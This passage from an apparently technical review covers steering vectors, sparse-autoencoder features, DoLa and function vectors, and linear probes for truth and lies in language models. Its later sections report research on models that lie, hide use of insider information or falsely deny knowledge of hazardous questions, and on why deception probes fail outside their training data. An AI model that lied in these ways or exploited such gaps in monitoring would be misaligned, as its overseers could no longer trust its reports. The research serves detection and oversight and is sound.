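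Braun concludes that some behaviours do not correspond to a single direction in the model's activations, so adding the same vector everywhere is too simple. The results fit this conclusion but are only indirect evidence for it, because the experiments measured how scattered the activations were and did not identify what shape the behaviour has instead. A badly written dataset that mixes several behaviours could produce the same scatter.

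More training questions would probably not help much either. Braun found that for most datasets, a vector computed from 150 questions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500. Vectors for unreliable behaviours needed more questions but also converged, so noisy estimates alone don't explain the failures.

### Vectors for faithful reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers hope to monitor this text, but it is a poor guide if the model leaves out something that influenced its answer. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could make models mention such influences. They took questions from three benchmarks and added a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor or a tip from an unethical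 insider. Another language model judged whether the written reasoning mentioned the cue.

The experiments used Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters and a Qwen 3.5 model with 9 billion. Steering reliably increased mentions of the cue only in the 12-billion-parameter model, and the increase varied widely. With the professor cue, the share of answers that mentioned it rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU (a broad exam), 10 on BBH (hard reasoning tasks) and 6 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

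The 6-point rise on GPQA is the difference between the 22% of answers that began to mention the cue under steering and the 16% that stopped mentioning it. An earlier paper by Occhipinti and colleagues reported that steering led the model to mention the cue in up to 46% of the answers that had originally omitted it. That measure excludes answers that already mentioned the cue, so it does not count losses, which the paper reported separately as below 5%. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted losses from gains, so their figures are lower and better reflect the overall effect.

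They then applied vectors built with one cue or benchmark to all the others. A transferred vector's effect correlated strongly with how well steering worked in the setting where they applied it (0.87 across cues and 0.97 across benchmarks), but only weakly with how well the vector worked in the setting where they built it (0.11 and 0.22). On the Qwen model, for example, vectors built on MMLU and BBH had no useful effect on their own benchmarks but increased mentions on GPQA.

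The higher pair of correlations is partly an artefact. Both quantities in each correlation came from the same test questions and the same unsteered answers, so a chance fluctuation would affect both. When the team measured them on separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to about 0.41 for cues and 0.75 for benchmarks. Smaller samples also lower a correlation. After a correction for this, both were consistent with a perfect correlation, though the estimate for cues was imprecise.

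This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding that success in the original setting predicted success elsewhere, because the two experiments changed different things. Tan and colleagues kept the dataset and changed the instructions, so a dataset that was easy to steer stayed easy. Nguyen and colleagues changed the benchmark or the cue, which also changed how easily the model could be steered. In both cases, the material the vector was used on strongly affected the result.

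How they built the vector also mattered little. Four methods, including one that used fixed template answers and another whose target text named no particular cue, all raised mentions of the cue on MMLU by 24 to 28 points. On MMLU, the model chose the cued answer about as often with steering (35%) as without it (32%), but the share of those choices it left unexplained fell from 31% to 5%, so steering did not work merely by drawing the model's attention to the cue.

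The experiment has some weaknesses. The team chose the steering layer separately for each setting, so some of the difference between benchmarks could come from the choice of layer. The team relied on one judge model and did not compare its verdicts with people's. Mentioning a cue also doesn't prove that the cue influenced the answer.

### One famous feature and 500 concepts

Researchers can also steer with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Each feature is a direction that the autoencoder learned from unlabelled activations, and researchers then infer what it represents from the texts that activate it. Templeton and colleagues found millions of these features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that was activated by both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it.

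The team held this feature at an artificially high value, and according to UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024), the model then brought up the bridge in every output, whatever the context. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* presented the altered model to the public in May 2024, and people could talk to it for a limited time. When the software writer Simon Willison asked it to name a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate" (Willison, *Golden Gate Claude*, 2024).

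This showed convincingly that at least one feature could control the topic of a large commercial model's output, but not how many other features would work as well. A model that constantly mentions a bridge is also less useful, and the demonstration did not need to show that steering could introduce a topic while the model still answered the question. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published five months later, described these first experiments as qualitative and aimed to test the technique further.

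Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested features and other methods on 500 concepts at each of four points: two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each concept they gave the model ten ordinary instructions, used five to choose the steering strength and scored the answers to the other five. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

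$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

This average heavily penalises a low rating. An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, and an answer with any rating of 0 scores 0. A fluent reply about the Golden Gate Bridge to a question about tax would therefore score 0.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. The table gives averages over the four points.

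| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Prompting's lead grew with model size, as its score rose from about 0.7 in the smaller model to 1.07 in the larger one while the scores for features hardly changed. The features also did worse than the difference in means, which uses the same subtraction as contrastive activation addition but builds the vector from whole responses with and without a concept. These concepts were mostly topics and kinds of text, so the low score for difference in means doesn't show how well the method steers behaviours such as corrigibility.

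The last two rows show why a method needs a separate test for each use. Using labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected a concept raised AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

Wu and colleagues cautioned that the features' poor results were partly due to their labels. An automatic system wrote the labels, and it tended to describe individual words and miss more abstract patterns. If a label misdescribes its feature, steering with that feature will seem to fail even when it has a strong and consistent effect.

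In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag posts by topic, and looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag. They discarded rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept the 50 best-matched pairs of feature and tag. On several forums, these features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA finetuning, although prompting still scored higher. The gap to prompting mostly closed when they looked only at whether the concept appeared in the answer.

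They also tested 100 random features with the original automatic labels, and these did about as badly as AxBench had reported. The improvement therefore came largely from the choice of features and labels. The method still worked on a different layer and four more forums that they had not used to tune it, but they did not try a second model.

Wu and colleagues measured average steering performance over a broad sample of labelled features, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the matches that looked most promising. Jørgensen and Hansen's result corrects the impression that sparse-autoencoder features are generally bad for steering, and it makes the Golden Gate feature look less like a lucky exception. But it doesn't help a developer who needs to control a particular concept for which the autoencoder has no good feature. For that developer, the share of concepts that have a matching feature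 matters as much as how well the best matches steer.

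## Steering methods retested on many models

Most of the studies in the previous section tested many behaviours or concepts on a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. DoLa is meant to make answers more factual, while function vectors and task vectors are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a single vector. All three methods had done well in their original papers, but in the retest their results varied widely from model to model.

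### How DoLa contrasts layers

A language model makes its prediction by multiplying the last layer's activation by a matrix $W_U$, which gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same matrix to an earlier layer:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(h_\ell W_U)$$

Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, which are roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at layer $\ell$.

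Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, built their method on the idea that later layers add facts. If the question is what the capital of Washington State is, "Seattle" may look plausible at every layer, while "Olympia" becomes likely only near the end. DoLa therefore favours tokens whose probability has grown. At each step it compares the final layer $N$ with an earlier layer $M$, which it picks from a set of candidates because its predictions differ most from the final ones. Each token $x$ then gets the score

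$$F(x) = \begin{cases}\log \dfrac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)} & \text{if } q_N(x) \ge \alpha \max_w q_N(w)\\[4pt] -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The cutoff $\alpha$, which Chuang and colleagues set to 0.1, excludes tokens to which the final layer assigns a low probability. Without the cutoff, a nonsense token could get the highest score because its probability had risen from one in a billion to one in a million. A softmax over the scores gives the new probabilities.

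Suppose the final layer gives Seattle 0.5 and Olympia 0.4, and the earlier layer gives them 0.5 and 0.05. The ratios are 1 and 8, so if no other token passes the cutoff, Olympia's final probability is 8/9, or about 0.89.

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa mainly on four sizes of the first Llama model. Da Silva and colleagues say the original results cover only this family, but the original paper's appendices include two others. DoLa improved MPT-7B's results on most tests but made GPT-2 Medium's worse, which Chuang and colleagues attribute to a small model's limited knowledge.

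### DoLa on ten models

Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models from seven families, using two multiple-choice benchmarks. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. Its MC1 score is the share of questions on which the model ranks the one correct option first, and its MC2 score is the share of probability the model gives to true answers when there are several. In the news part of FACTOR, the model chooses the factually correct continuation of a passage.

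For each model, the team tried four ranges of candidate layers, then six values of $\alpha$ with the best range. It reported the setting with the highest MC1, or the highest accuracy on FACTOR, and this choice should favour DoLa. The table shows each score without and with DoLa.

| Model | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 | FACTOR news (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 → 0.32 | 0.41 → 0.52 | 58 → 63 |
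| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.43 → 0.44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 76 → 76 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 → 0.26 | 0.37 → 0.52 | 51 → 48 |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.48 → 0.48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 → 0.37 | 0.58 → 0.51 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.54 → 0.54 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 → 0.35 | 0.56 → 0.56 | 85 → 86 |
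| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.46 | 82 → 82 |

Only Llama 1 improved clearly on both benchmarks. Pythia improved on TruthfulQA but lost three points on FACTOR, and the other eight models gained almost nothing or got worse.

The MC2 column depends partly on how the team chose the settings. In the largest Qwen model, MC2 fell from 0.63 to 0.46 at the setting with the best MC1, but only to 0.60 with $\alpha$ at 0.1. In Mistral, a cutoff of 0.9 raised MC2 to 0.53 but lowered MC1 to 0.27, so it could have been called a success on MC2 alone. The paper also gives two unsteered MC2 values for the smaller Qwen model, 0.58 in the main results and 0.49 in an appendix. With the lower value, DoLa's loss would become a slight gain.

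### The missing softmax

Chuang and colleagues published an MC2 score of 0.64 for Llama 1 7B, not 0.52. The difference comes from how they scored the answers.

A model normally scores a multiple-choice answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. A log-probability is never above zero, so an extra token can't raise the total. Chuang and colleagues left out the final softmax and added up the raw values of $F$ instead. Da Silva and colleagues found that these values were positive, so every extra token raised an answer's score. For example, a false answer of three tokens worth 0.8 each would total 2.4, while a true answer of six tokens worth 0.5 each would total 3.0 and win because it is longer. Favoring longer answers helps on TruthfulQA questions where the true answer is the longest.

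Chuang and colleagues had disclosed in an appendix that they left out the softmax for this benchmark because the scores were better without it. They reported an MC2 of 0.52 with the softmax and 0.64 without it, so the retest reproduced their lower figure.

To show the effect of length alone, Da Silva and colleagues took Llama 1 without DoLa, shifted its logits so that they were all positive, added 20 to each and skipped the softmax. MC2 rose from 0.41 to 0.62, about the same as with DoLa without the softmax. The same change raised MC2 in all ten models.

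Omitting the softmax is a scoring error, separate from any failure to generalise, and testing more models would not have exposed it. Without the softmax, DoLa seems to raise MC2 from 0.48 to 0.63 in Mistral and from 0.40 to 0.61 in OLMo, but with correct scoring it improves neither. A team that copied the original scoring would have seen gains in eight of the ten models. The failure to generalise shows up only after the correction, when Llama 1 still gains 0.11 and most of the other models gain nothing.

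The scoring error also leaves some of the original evidence intact. The gain of 12 to 17 percentage points in Chuang and colleagues' abstract comes from free-form answers, which the model wrote by choosing the highest-scoring token at each step. Softmax doesn't change which token scores highest, so the length problem can't arise there. Da Silva and colleagues did not repeat this test because it relied on a GPT-3 grader that OpenAI no longer offers. It is still unclear whether the free-form gains extend beyond Llama 1 and MPT-7B.

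Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) later got a different result for Mistral. In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, they found that DoLa raised its MC2 from 0.48 to 0.56. Their unsteered score matches that of Da Silva and colleagues, so the disagreement must come from how each team applied or scored DoLa. Sakai and colleagues followed the original evaluation protocol but don't specify whether that included leaving out the softmax. Both teams found that DoLa makes no difference to Mistral on FACTOR's news passages. However, Sakai and colleagues found a four-point gain on FACTOR's Wikipedia passages, which Da Silva and colleagues did not use, so DoLa may still help Mistral with some material.

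Other recent results for contrasts between layers are mostly poor. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tried 24 settings on 400 questions that a model had answered confidently, half of them wrongly. Among settings that kept at least 97% of the right answers, the best gained only two to four correct answers overall. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) found that DoLa's effect on audio models was inconsistent and sometimes negative.

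### How function vectors and task vectors work

A model that reads "hot → cold, tall → short, early →" will usually continue with "late". It has learned the task from the examples without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. Function vectors and task vectors are two attempts to capture the task in one vector, so that the model can do the task without examples.

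Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built theirs from attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention module. They first averaged the output of each head $a$ over the prompts $P_t$ that demonstrate task $t$:

$$\bar a^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t} a(p)$$

To find the heads that matter, they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt $\tilde p$ no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured how far the probability of the correct answer $y$ rose:

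$$\text{effect}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ a := \bar a^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

They averaged this effect over prompts and tasks and kept the set $\mathcal A$ of heads with the largest average effects. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they kept ten heads. The function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs, $v_t = \sum_{a\in\mathcal A}\bar a^{\,t}$.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) used a simpler method in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They gave the model the examples followed by a dummy query, and copied the activation at the last arrow from one middle layer as the task vector $\theta$. Because the query was a dummy, $\theta$ could not contain the answer to the real one. They then ran the model on the real query alone, replacing the activation at the same layer with $\theta$ ($h_\ell \leftarrow \theta$). By contrast, researchers add a function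 vector to the activation with a strength $\lambda$, like any other steering vector.

Function vectors and task vectors both worked well at first. On six tasks, function vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the largest Llama 2 model's from 8% to 84%. These figures count only queries that the model could answer when given ten examples. Across 18 tasks, task vectors kept about 80 to 90% of normal in-context accuracy.

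Todd and colleagues used five models and Hendel and colleagues used seven, but all of these models came from just two developers, Meta and the research group EleutherAI.

### Function and task vectors on up to 36 models

Da Silva and colleagues tested 11 one-word tasks. The model had to give an antonym, a past tense or a country's capital, or translate between English and four other languages. For each task, they compared each model's accuracy with a vector and no examples to its accuracy with five examples and no vector. A model that scores 80% with examples and 60% with the vector has recovered 75% of its performance. The table gives the share of model–task pairs that reached each level of recovery.

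| Method | 50% recovered | 75% recovered | 90% recovered | 100% recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With default settings, function vectors recovered at least half of the five-example performance in fewer than half of the pairs. Searching over the layer, the number of heads and the strength $\lambda$ helped a great deal, but about a quarter still fell short.

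The figures after the search are optimistic, because the team reported the best combination's accuracy on the same 50 word pairs it had used to compare all the combinations, of which there are about 2,000 in a 32-layer model. An accuracy measured on 50 pairs has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so some of the winning combinations probably came out best by chance. The default row may be somewhat pessimistic, because the team tried only 2 or 16 heads in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and 2 or 64 in larger ones. Todd and colleagues had used 50 heads in a 13-billion-parameter model and 100 in a 70-billion-parameter one.

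Task vectors did best in large models, and they worked fairly well in all seven that the team tested with at least 13 billion parameters. This is encouraging for developers, whose products usually run on large models, but all seven came from just two families, Llama and Qwen. The team left Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 out of the task-vector test because of software changes. Size didn't help function vectors in the same way, as they did especially badly in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

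Models trained to follow instructions responded better on average to function vectors than the base models did, but worse to task vectors. A team that had tested only one method could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about steering in chat models.

The retest did not take much computing time. The team estimates that the function vector experiments took about 1,050 hours of processor time for all 36 models. Building the vectors and running the search on one task took a little over two hours for a small model. A developer who wants to use a function vector can reasonably run the search on its own model, but needs labelled examples and should keep some of them back for a final test.

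### Do the methods' assumptions explain the failures?

Da Silva and colleagues argue that the methods rest on false assumptions about how models work. DoLa is based on the assumption that facts build up gradually over the layers. They used the logit lens to track the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers on TruthfulQA. In many models, both stayed low and then shot up at the same late layer.

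This would explain why DoLa often does nothing. If an earlier layer gives both Seattle and Olympia a probability of 0.001 and the final layer gives them 0.5 and 0.4, the ratios are 500 and 400, so Seattle still ranks first by the same margin as without DoLa.

A late jump is a problem for DoLa even if the model knows the answer earlier, since DoLa reads the layers through the logit lens. It is weaker evidence about when the model works out the answer, because the logit lens can miss information. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found that a vector could make a Llama model name capital cities with 88% accuracy, although the logit lens put the right answer in its top ten for only 6% of countries, even at its best layer. A small neural network trained on the same activations recovered part of the missing information.

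Function vectors are based on the assumption that a few attention heads carry the task. This is sometimes true, as in GPT-J, where a vector built from 2 of the model's 448 heads was nearly as good as any at naming capitals. But in a Mistral model with 1,024 heads, the vector for the same task had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Translating from English also took more heads than translating into it.

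The long list of heads in Mistral could also result from how Todd and colleagues ranked heads, which was by their average effect over all tasks. If each task in a model depends on a few heads of its own, those heads may rank low on average, and the vector will need many heads to include them. Da Silva and colleagues found that a few shared heads served every task in GPT-J, while the important heads in a Llama 3.1 model varied with the task. Ranking heads separately for each task could show whether the information is spread across many heads or held in a few that rank low on average.

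They also looked for what caused the differences between models. Developers now often add a second stage of pretraining on better data, which might have produced the late jump. In OLMo, the one model whose intermediate versions they could examine, the jump appeared early in the first stage and hardly changed after the second. They compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes and other design features, and found no pattern that explained which ones resisted steering. Because the models also differed in training data and methods, the comparison could not isolate a cause, and nobody can yet tell from a model's specification whether one of these methods will work on it.

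### Later tests on several models

None of the three original teams appears to have published a reply. Nadaf's results are more favourable to function vectors, though the test was easier to pass. The test covered 12 tasks and six models, the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral. Nadaf built each vector by subtracting the average activation without examples from the average with them, rather than by adding up the outputs of selected heads. Steering worked in 68 of the 72 combinations of task and model, by the paper's count.

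Nadaf counted any accuracy above 10% as success, whereas Da Silva and colleagues compared each result with the model's performance when given examples. Nadaf's count also seems to include one case below the 10% threshold. The paper lists naming a word's broader category ("dog" to "animal") as steerable in the base Llama model but elsewhere gives its accuracy as 8.5%. The same task reached 90% in the base Gemma model. Capitalising a word worked at least 41% of the time in Llama and Gemma but less than 9% of the time in Mistral.

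Rewording the prompt mattered much less. Nadaf wrote eight templates for each task and tested each vector on the seven templates that had not produced it. In the base Llama model, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points, if at all, on eight of the nine tasks. On the other task, translation from English to Spanish, it fell from 83% to 66%. For simple tasks like these, a developer would learn more from testing a second model family than from testing another set of templates. Earlier experiments on behaviours such as corrigibility had suggested the opposite, since behaviours that were easy to steer in one chat model were mostly easy to steer in another.

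A steering method can also seem to transfer well if researchers check only for its intended effect and not for damage elsewhere. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared 13 ways of steering a small Gemma 2 model, including plain prompting, and then changed the language of the prompts. The intended concept usually appeared about as strongly as before. But in the new languages, 11 of the 13 methods did more harm to the model's ability to follow instructions, and nine did more harm to its fluency.

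## Truth and lie probes outside their training data

While the retests of DoLa and function vectors mostly used different models, researchers have more often retested probes on different text. They have repeatedly found that probes with near-perfect scores on their own dataset perform at chance on another, or even rank its examples backwards. In several cases they also worked out what the probe was detecting instead of truth.

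### How researchers train a linear probe

A linear probe gives each activation $h$ the score $w \cdot h + b$. Researchers commonly use labelled examples to choose the direction $w$ and the constant $b$ in one of two ways. The simpler way sets $w$ to the difference of means, $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, the same subtraction of average activations that produces many steering vectors.

The other is logistic regression, which turns each score into a probability and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels. With $N$ examples, labelled $y_i = 1$ or $y_i = -1$, it finds

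$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term is small when positive examples have high scores and negative ones have low scores. The second term discourages large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can find different directions. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a model that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated property along another, with the two directions not at right angles. Logistic regression tilts its direction $w$ away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the other property. The difference of means recovers the truth direction because the other property averages out, but only if that property is unrelated to truth in the training data.

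Neither method can identify which of several suitable directions is the right one. A linear probe with several thousand weights can usually fit even random labels on, say, 800 statements, and infinitely many directions fit equally well. Testing on held-out statements reveals which directions fit by accident, but not which rely on a shortcut feature, another property that correlates with truth throughout the dataset.

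### A worked example with the word "not"

Suppose a model's activations have two entries. The first is 1 for a false statement and 0 for a true one. The second is 3 if the statement contains the word "not" and 0 if it doesn't. A team trains a probe for falsehood on a dataset in which every false statement happens to contain "not".

| Use | Statement | False? | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
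| Training | Lyon is in France | No | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Training | Lyon is not in France | Yes | (1, 3) | 10 |
| Testing | Lyon is in Japan | Yes | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Testing | Lyon is not in Japan | No | (0, 3) | 9 |

The difference of means is $w = (1, 3)$, and logistic regression finds the same direction. The scores in the table are the dot products with $w$. The false statement scores higher in training, so the AUROC is 1, but the true statement scores higher in testing, so the AUROC drops to 0.

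The direction (1, 0), which detects only falsehood, would have had an AUROC of 1 on both pairs, while (0, 1), which detects only "not", would have had 1 in training and 0 in testing. Any direction $(a, b)$ with $a + 3b > 0$ separates the training pair, but it ranks the test pair correctly only if $a > 3b$. Both training methods relied mostly on "not" because the word changes the activation three times as much as falsehood does. If the team had trained on all four statements, the average activations would have been (1, 1.5) for false statements and (0, 1.5) for true ones, and the difference would have been (1, 0).

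### Early truth probes and negation

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained small neural networks on the activations of Meta's OPT model to classify statements as true or false. They used 6,084 statements on six topics, such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. The probes were fairly accurate on this out-of-distribution test, but only the topic changed, and few of the statements contained a negation.

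In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for a Llama model with 33 billion parameters. On scientific facts, a topic left out of training, the probes were right 81 to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. When they negated the facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%, which is worse than guessing. They then added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but the new probes still scored only 53 to 60% on the negated facts.

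The other method, by Burns and colleagues (2022), needs no labels. Contrast-consistent search uses pairs made of a statement and its negation, and trains a probe to output a probability for each, $p^+$ and $p^-$. For each pair, training minimises

$$(1-p^+-p^-)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is zero when one of them is 0, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. But properties other than truth can also meet both conditions. For example, a probe that outputs 1 for every sentence without "not" and 0 for every sentence with it also brings the total to zero.

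Burns and colleagues tried to remove this danger by rescaling the activations of the plain and negated statements separately, but this didn't work in Levinstein and Herrmann's test. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for plain statements and 0.04 for negated ones, although only about half of each group was true. Accuracy ranged from 50 to 57% over many attempts. The lowest possible score is 50%, because the probe has no labels to identify which answer means "true".

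This result doesn't overturn the original experiments. Burns and colleagues often reported accuracy above 80%, but they used longer prompts, such as film reviews, and mostly models of a different type. On GPT-J, the only model they tested that is built like Llama, they reported 62%. Levinstein and Herrmann used just one model, so their result doesn't show how often probes in other models detect the absence of "not" instead of truth.

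They expected more examples of negation to produce better probes, but argued that other shortcuts would remain. Researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of these are also widely believed, easy to check online and acceptable to say in public. A probe that detects "true and widely believed" would do very well on such data. Adding common misconceptions would rule out that shortcut, but researchers can't rule out every alternative without including statements they can't label.

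### Probable text and truth across tasks

Language models learn to predict text, so a probe might also detect whether a statement is probable. In their own datasets, Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability that the largest Llama 2 model gave it. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about where cities are and 0.95 for statements about the meaning of Spanish words. When they added "not" to the statements, the correlations became −0.63 and −0.89. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives France the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false.

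A probe that detects probable text would therefore look like an excellent truth probe on both plain datasets but fail on both negated ones. To check for this shortcut, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on plain and negated statements together. They also made a dataset of text that is neither true nor false and ends in a likely or an unlikely word.

Marks and Tegmark found that whether different kinds of statement share a truth direction depends on the size of the model. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separate along one direction, and those of the form "x is smaller than y" separate along the opposite one. A probe trained on the first kind would probably rank false statements of the second kind above true ones. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separate along a shared direction. Marks and Tegmark concluded that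 large enough models represent the truth of simple factual statements as a direction. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) studied the negation problem further in *Truth is Universal* and reported a classifier that recognised simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and more complex lies with 95%.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested probes on models' own answers rather than on simple statements, which are a narrow kind of text. They used seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and three models from different developers, with up to 8 billion parameters. For each dataset, they trained a probe to predict whether the model's answer was correct. Probes carried over fairly well between similar collections of general-knowledge questions, but mostly did badly on other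 tasks.

The paper then compares the directions of the probes. Two of the general-knowledge probes had a cosine similarity above 0.7, but for most pairs it was below 0.5, which the paper describes as nearly orthogonal. This is a loose use of the term, because activations in the main model have 3,584 entries, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A cosine of 0.4 would therefore still suggest that two probes have something in common. The more similar two probes were, the better they worked on each other's tasks, but similarity accounted for only about a third of the variation.

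Low similarity alone would be weak evidence that a model represents truth differently in each task, because many directions can fit the same data. Azizian and colleagues therefore tried to build a probe for each task by combining the directions from the other six. Even the best combination for a task did worse than a probe trained directly on it, so the other probes lacked information that the task required. But these probes predict whether an answer is correct, which depends partly on how confident the model is. A model that makes an arithmetic mistake may have no internal sign that the answer is false, so the results don't contradict Marks and Tegmark's findings about simple facts.

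### Lie probes and Liars' Bench

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, which excludes honest mistakes. It takes the model's belief to be whatever the model says consistently when it has no reason to lie.

Earlier that year, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to be either honest or dishonest, followed each instruction with the same true facts, and trained a logistic regression to tell the two cases apart from the activations on those facts. Because the facts were identical in both cases, the probe had to detect whatever the instruction had changed. On this one model, AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across their test datasets, which included role-played deception.

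*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' code set the alarm threshold differently from their paper. According to the paper, each response is scored by the average of its token scores, and the threshold is set so that 1% of ordinary responses raise an alarm. The code instead pooled the scores of individual tokens and set the threshold at the level that 1% of tokens exceeded. Cooney and colleagues reproduced the published recall (the share of lies a detector catches) of 96% on the role-play dataset with the code's threshold, but got only 73.2% with the paper's. The error doesn't affect the AUROC scores.

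Liars' Bench then tested lie detectors much more widely, on seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest responses written by the four models it tests. In one dataset, a model tries to convince the user of something untrue about itself. In another, a model acting as a trader hides its use of inside information. Two more use models that Kretschmar and colleagues trained to lie, for example about knowing the user's gender. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions were close to chance on most of the datasets, using a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers.

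### Lies that deny knowledge

The hardest dataset is the harm-pressure knowledge report. The model reads a multiple-choice question from WMDP, a collection of questions about hazardous knowledge, and must say only whether it knows the answer. If earlier tests showed that it does, "I do not know the answer" counts as a lie. On Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's standard probe had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

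Changing the model or the type of probe doesn't solve the problem. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tried six types of probe, including one that can capture interactions between entries of the activation, at two depths in a Mistral model. In 11 of the 12 tests the AUROC was between 0.12 and 0.19, and in the other it was 0.42. A probe trained on half of this dataset and tested on the other half reached about 0.95. Choosing another layer can help, as Al Zami and colleagues found for Llama. A probe with the same kind of training data ranked the lies well at the middle layer, although it still flagged none of them at the benchmark's threshold.

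They traced much of the difficulty to wording. Of the 139 lies in Llama's version of the dataset, 125 are denials of knowledge. Calling every denial a lie, without using the activations, would give an AUROC of 0.916. The dataset is therefore easy for a detector that happens to associate denials with lying, and very hard for one that associates them with honesty. This also casts doubt on the 0.95 that Moustafa and colleagues obtained, because a probe trained on this dataset may have learned to recognise denials rather than lies.

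Al Zami and colleagues ran a stricter test using only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." In Llama's version, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. They tested directions built from role-play, which an earlier paper had proposed to avoid depending on any one dataset of lies. Such a direction is the model's average activation while it plays deceptive characters minus its average while it plays honest ones. On the full dataset, the published direction had an AUROC of 0.148, almost as bad as the standard probe.

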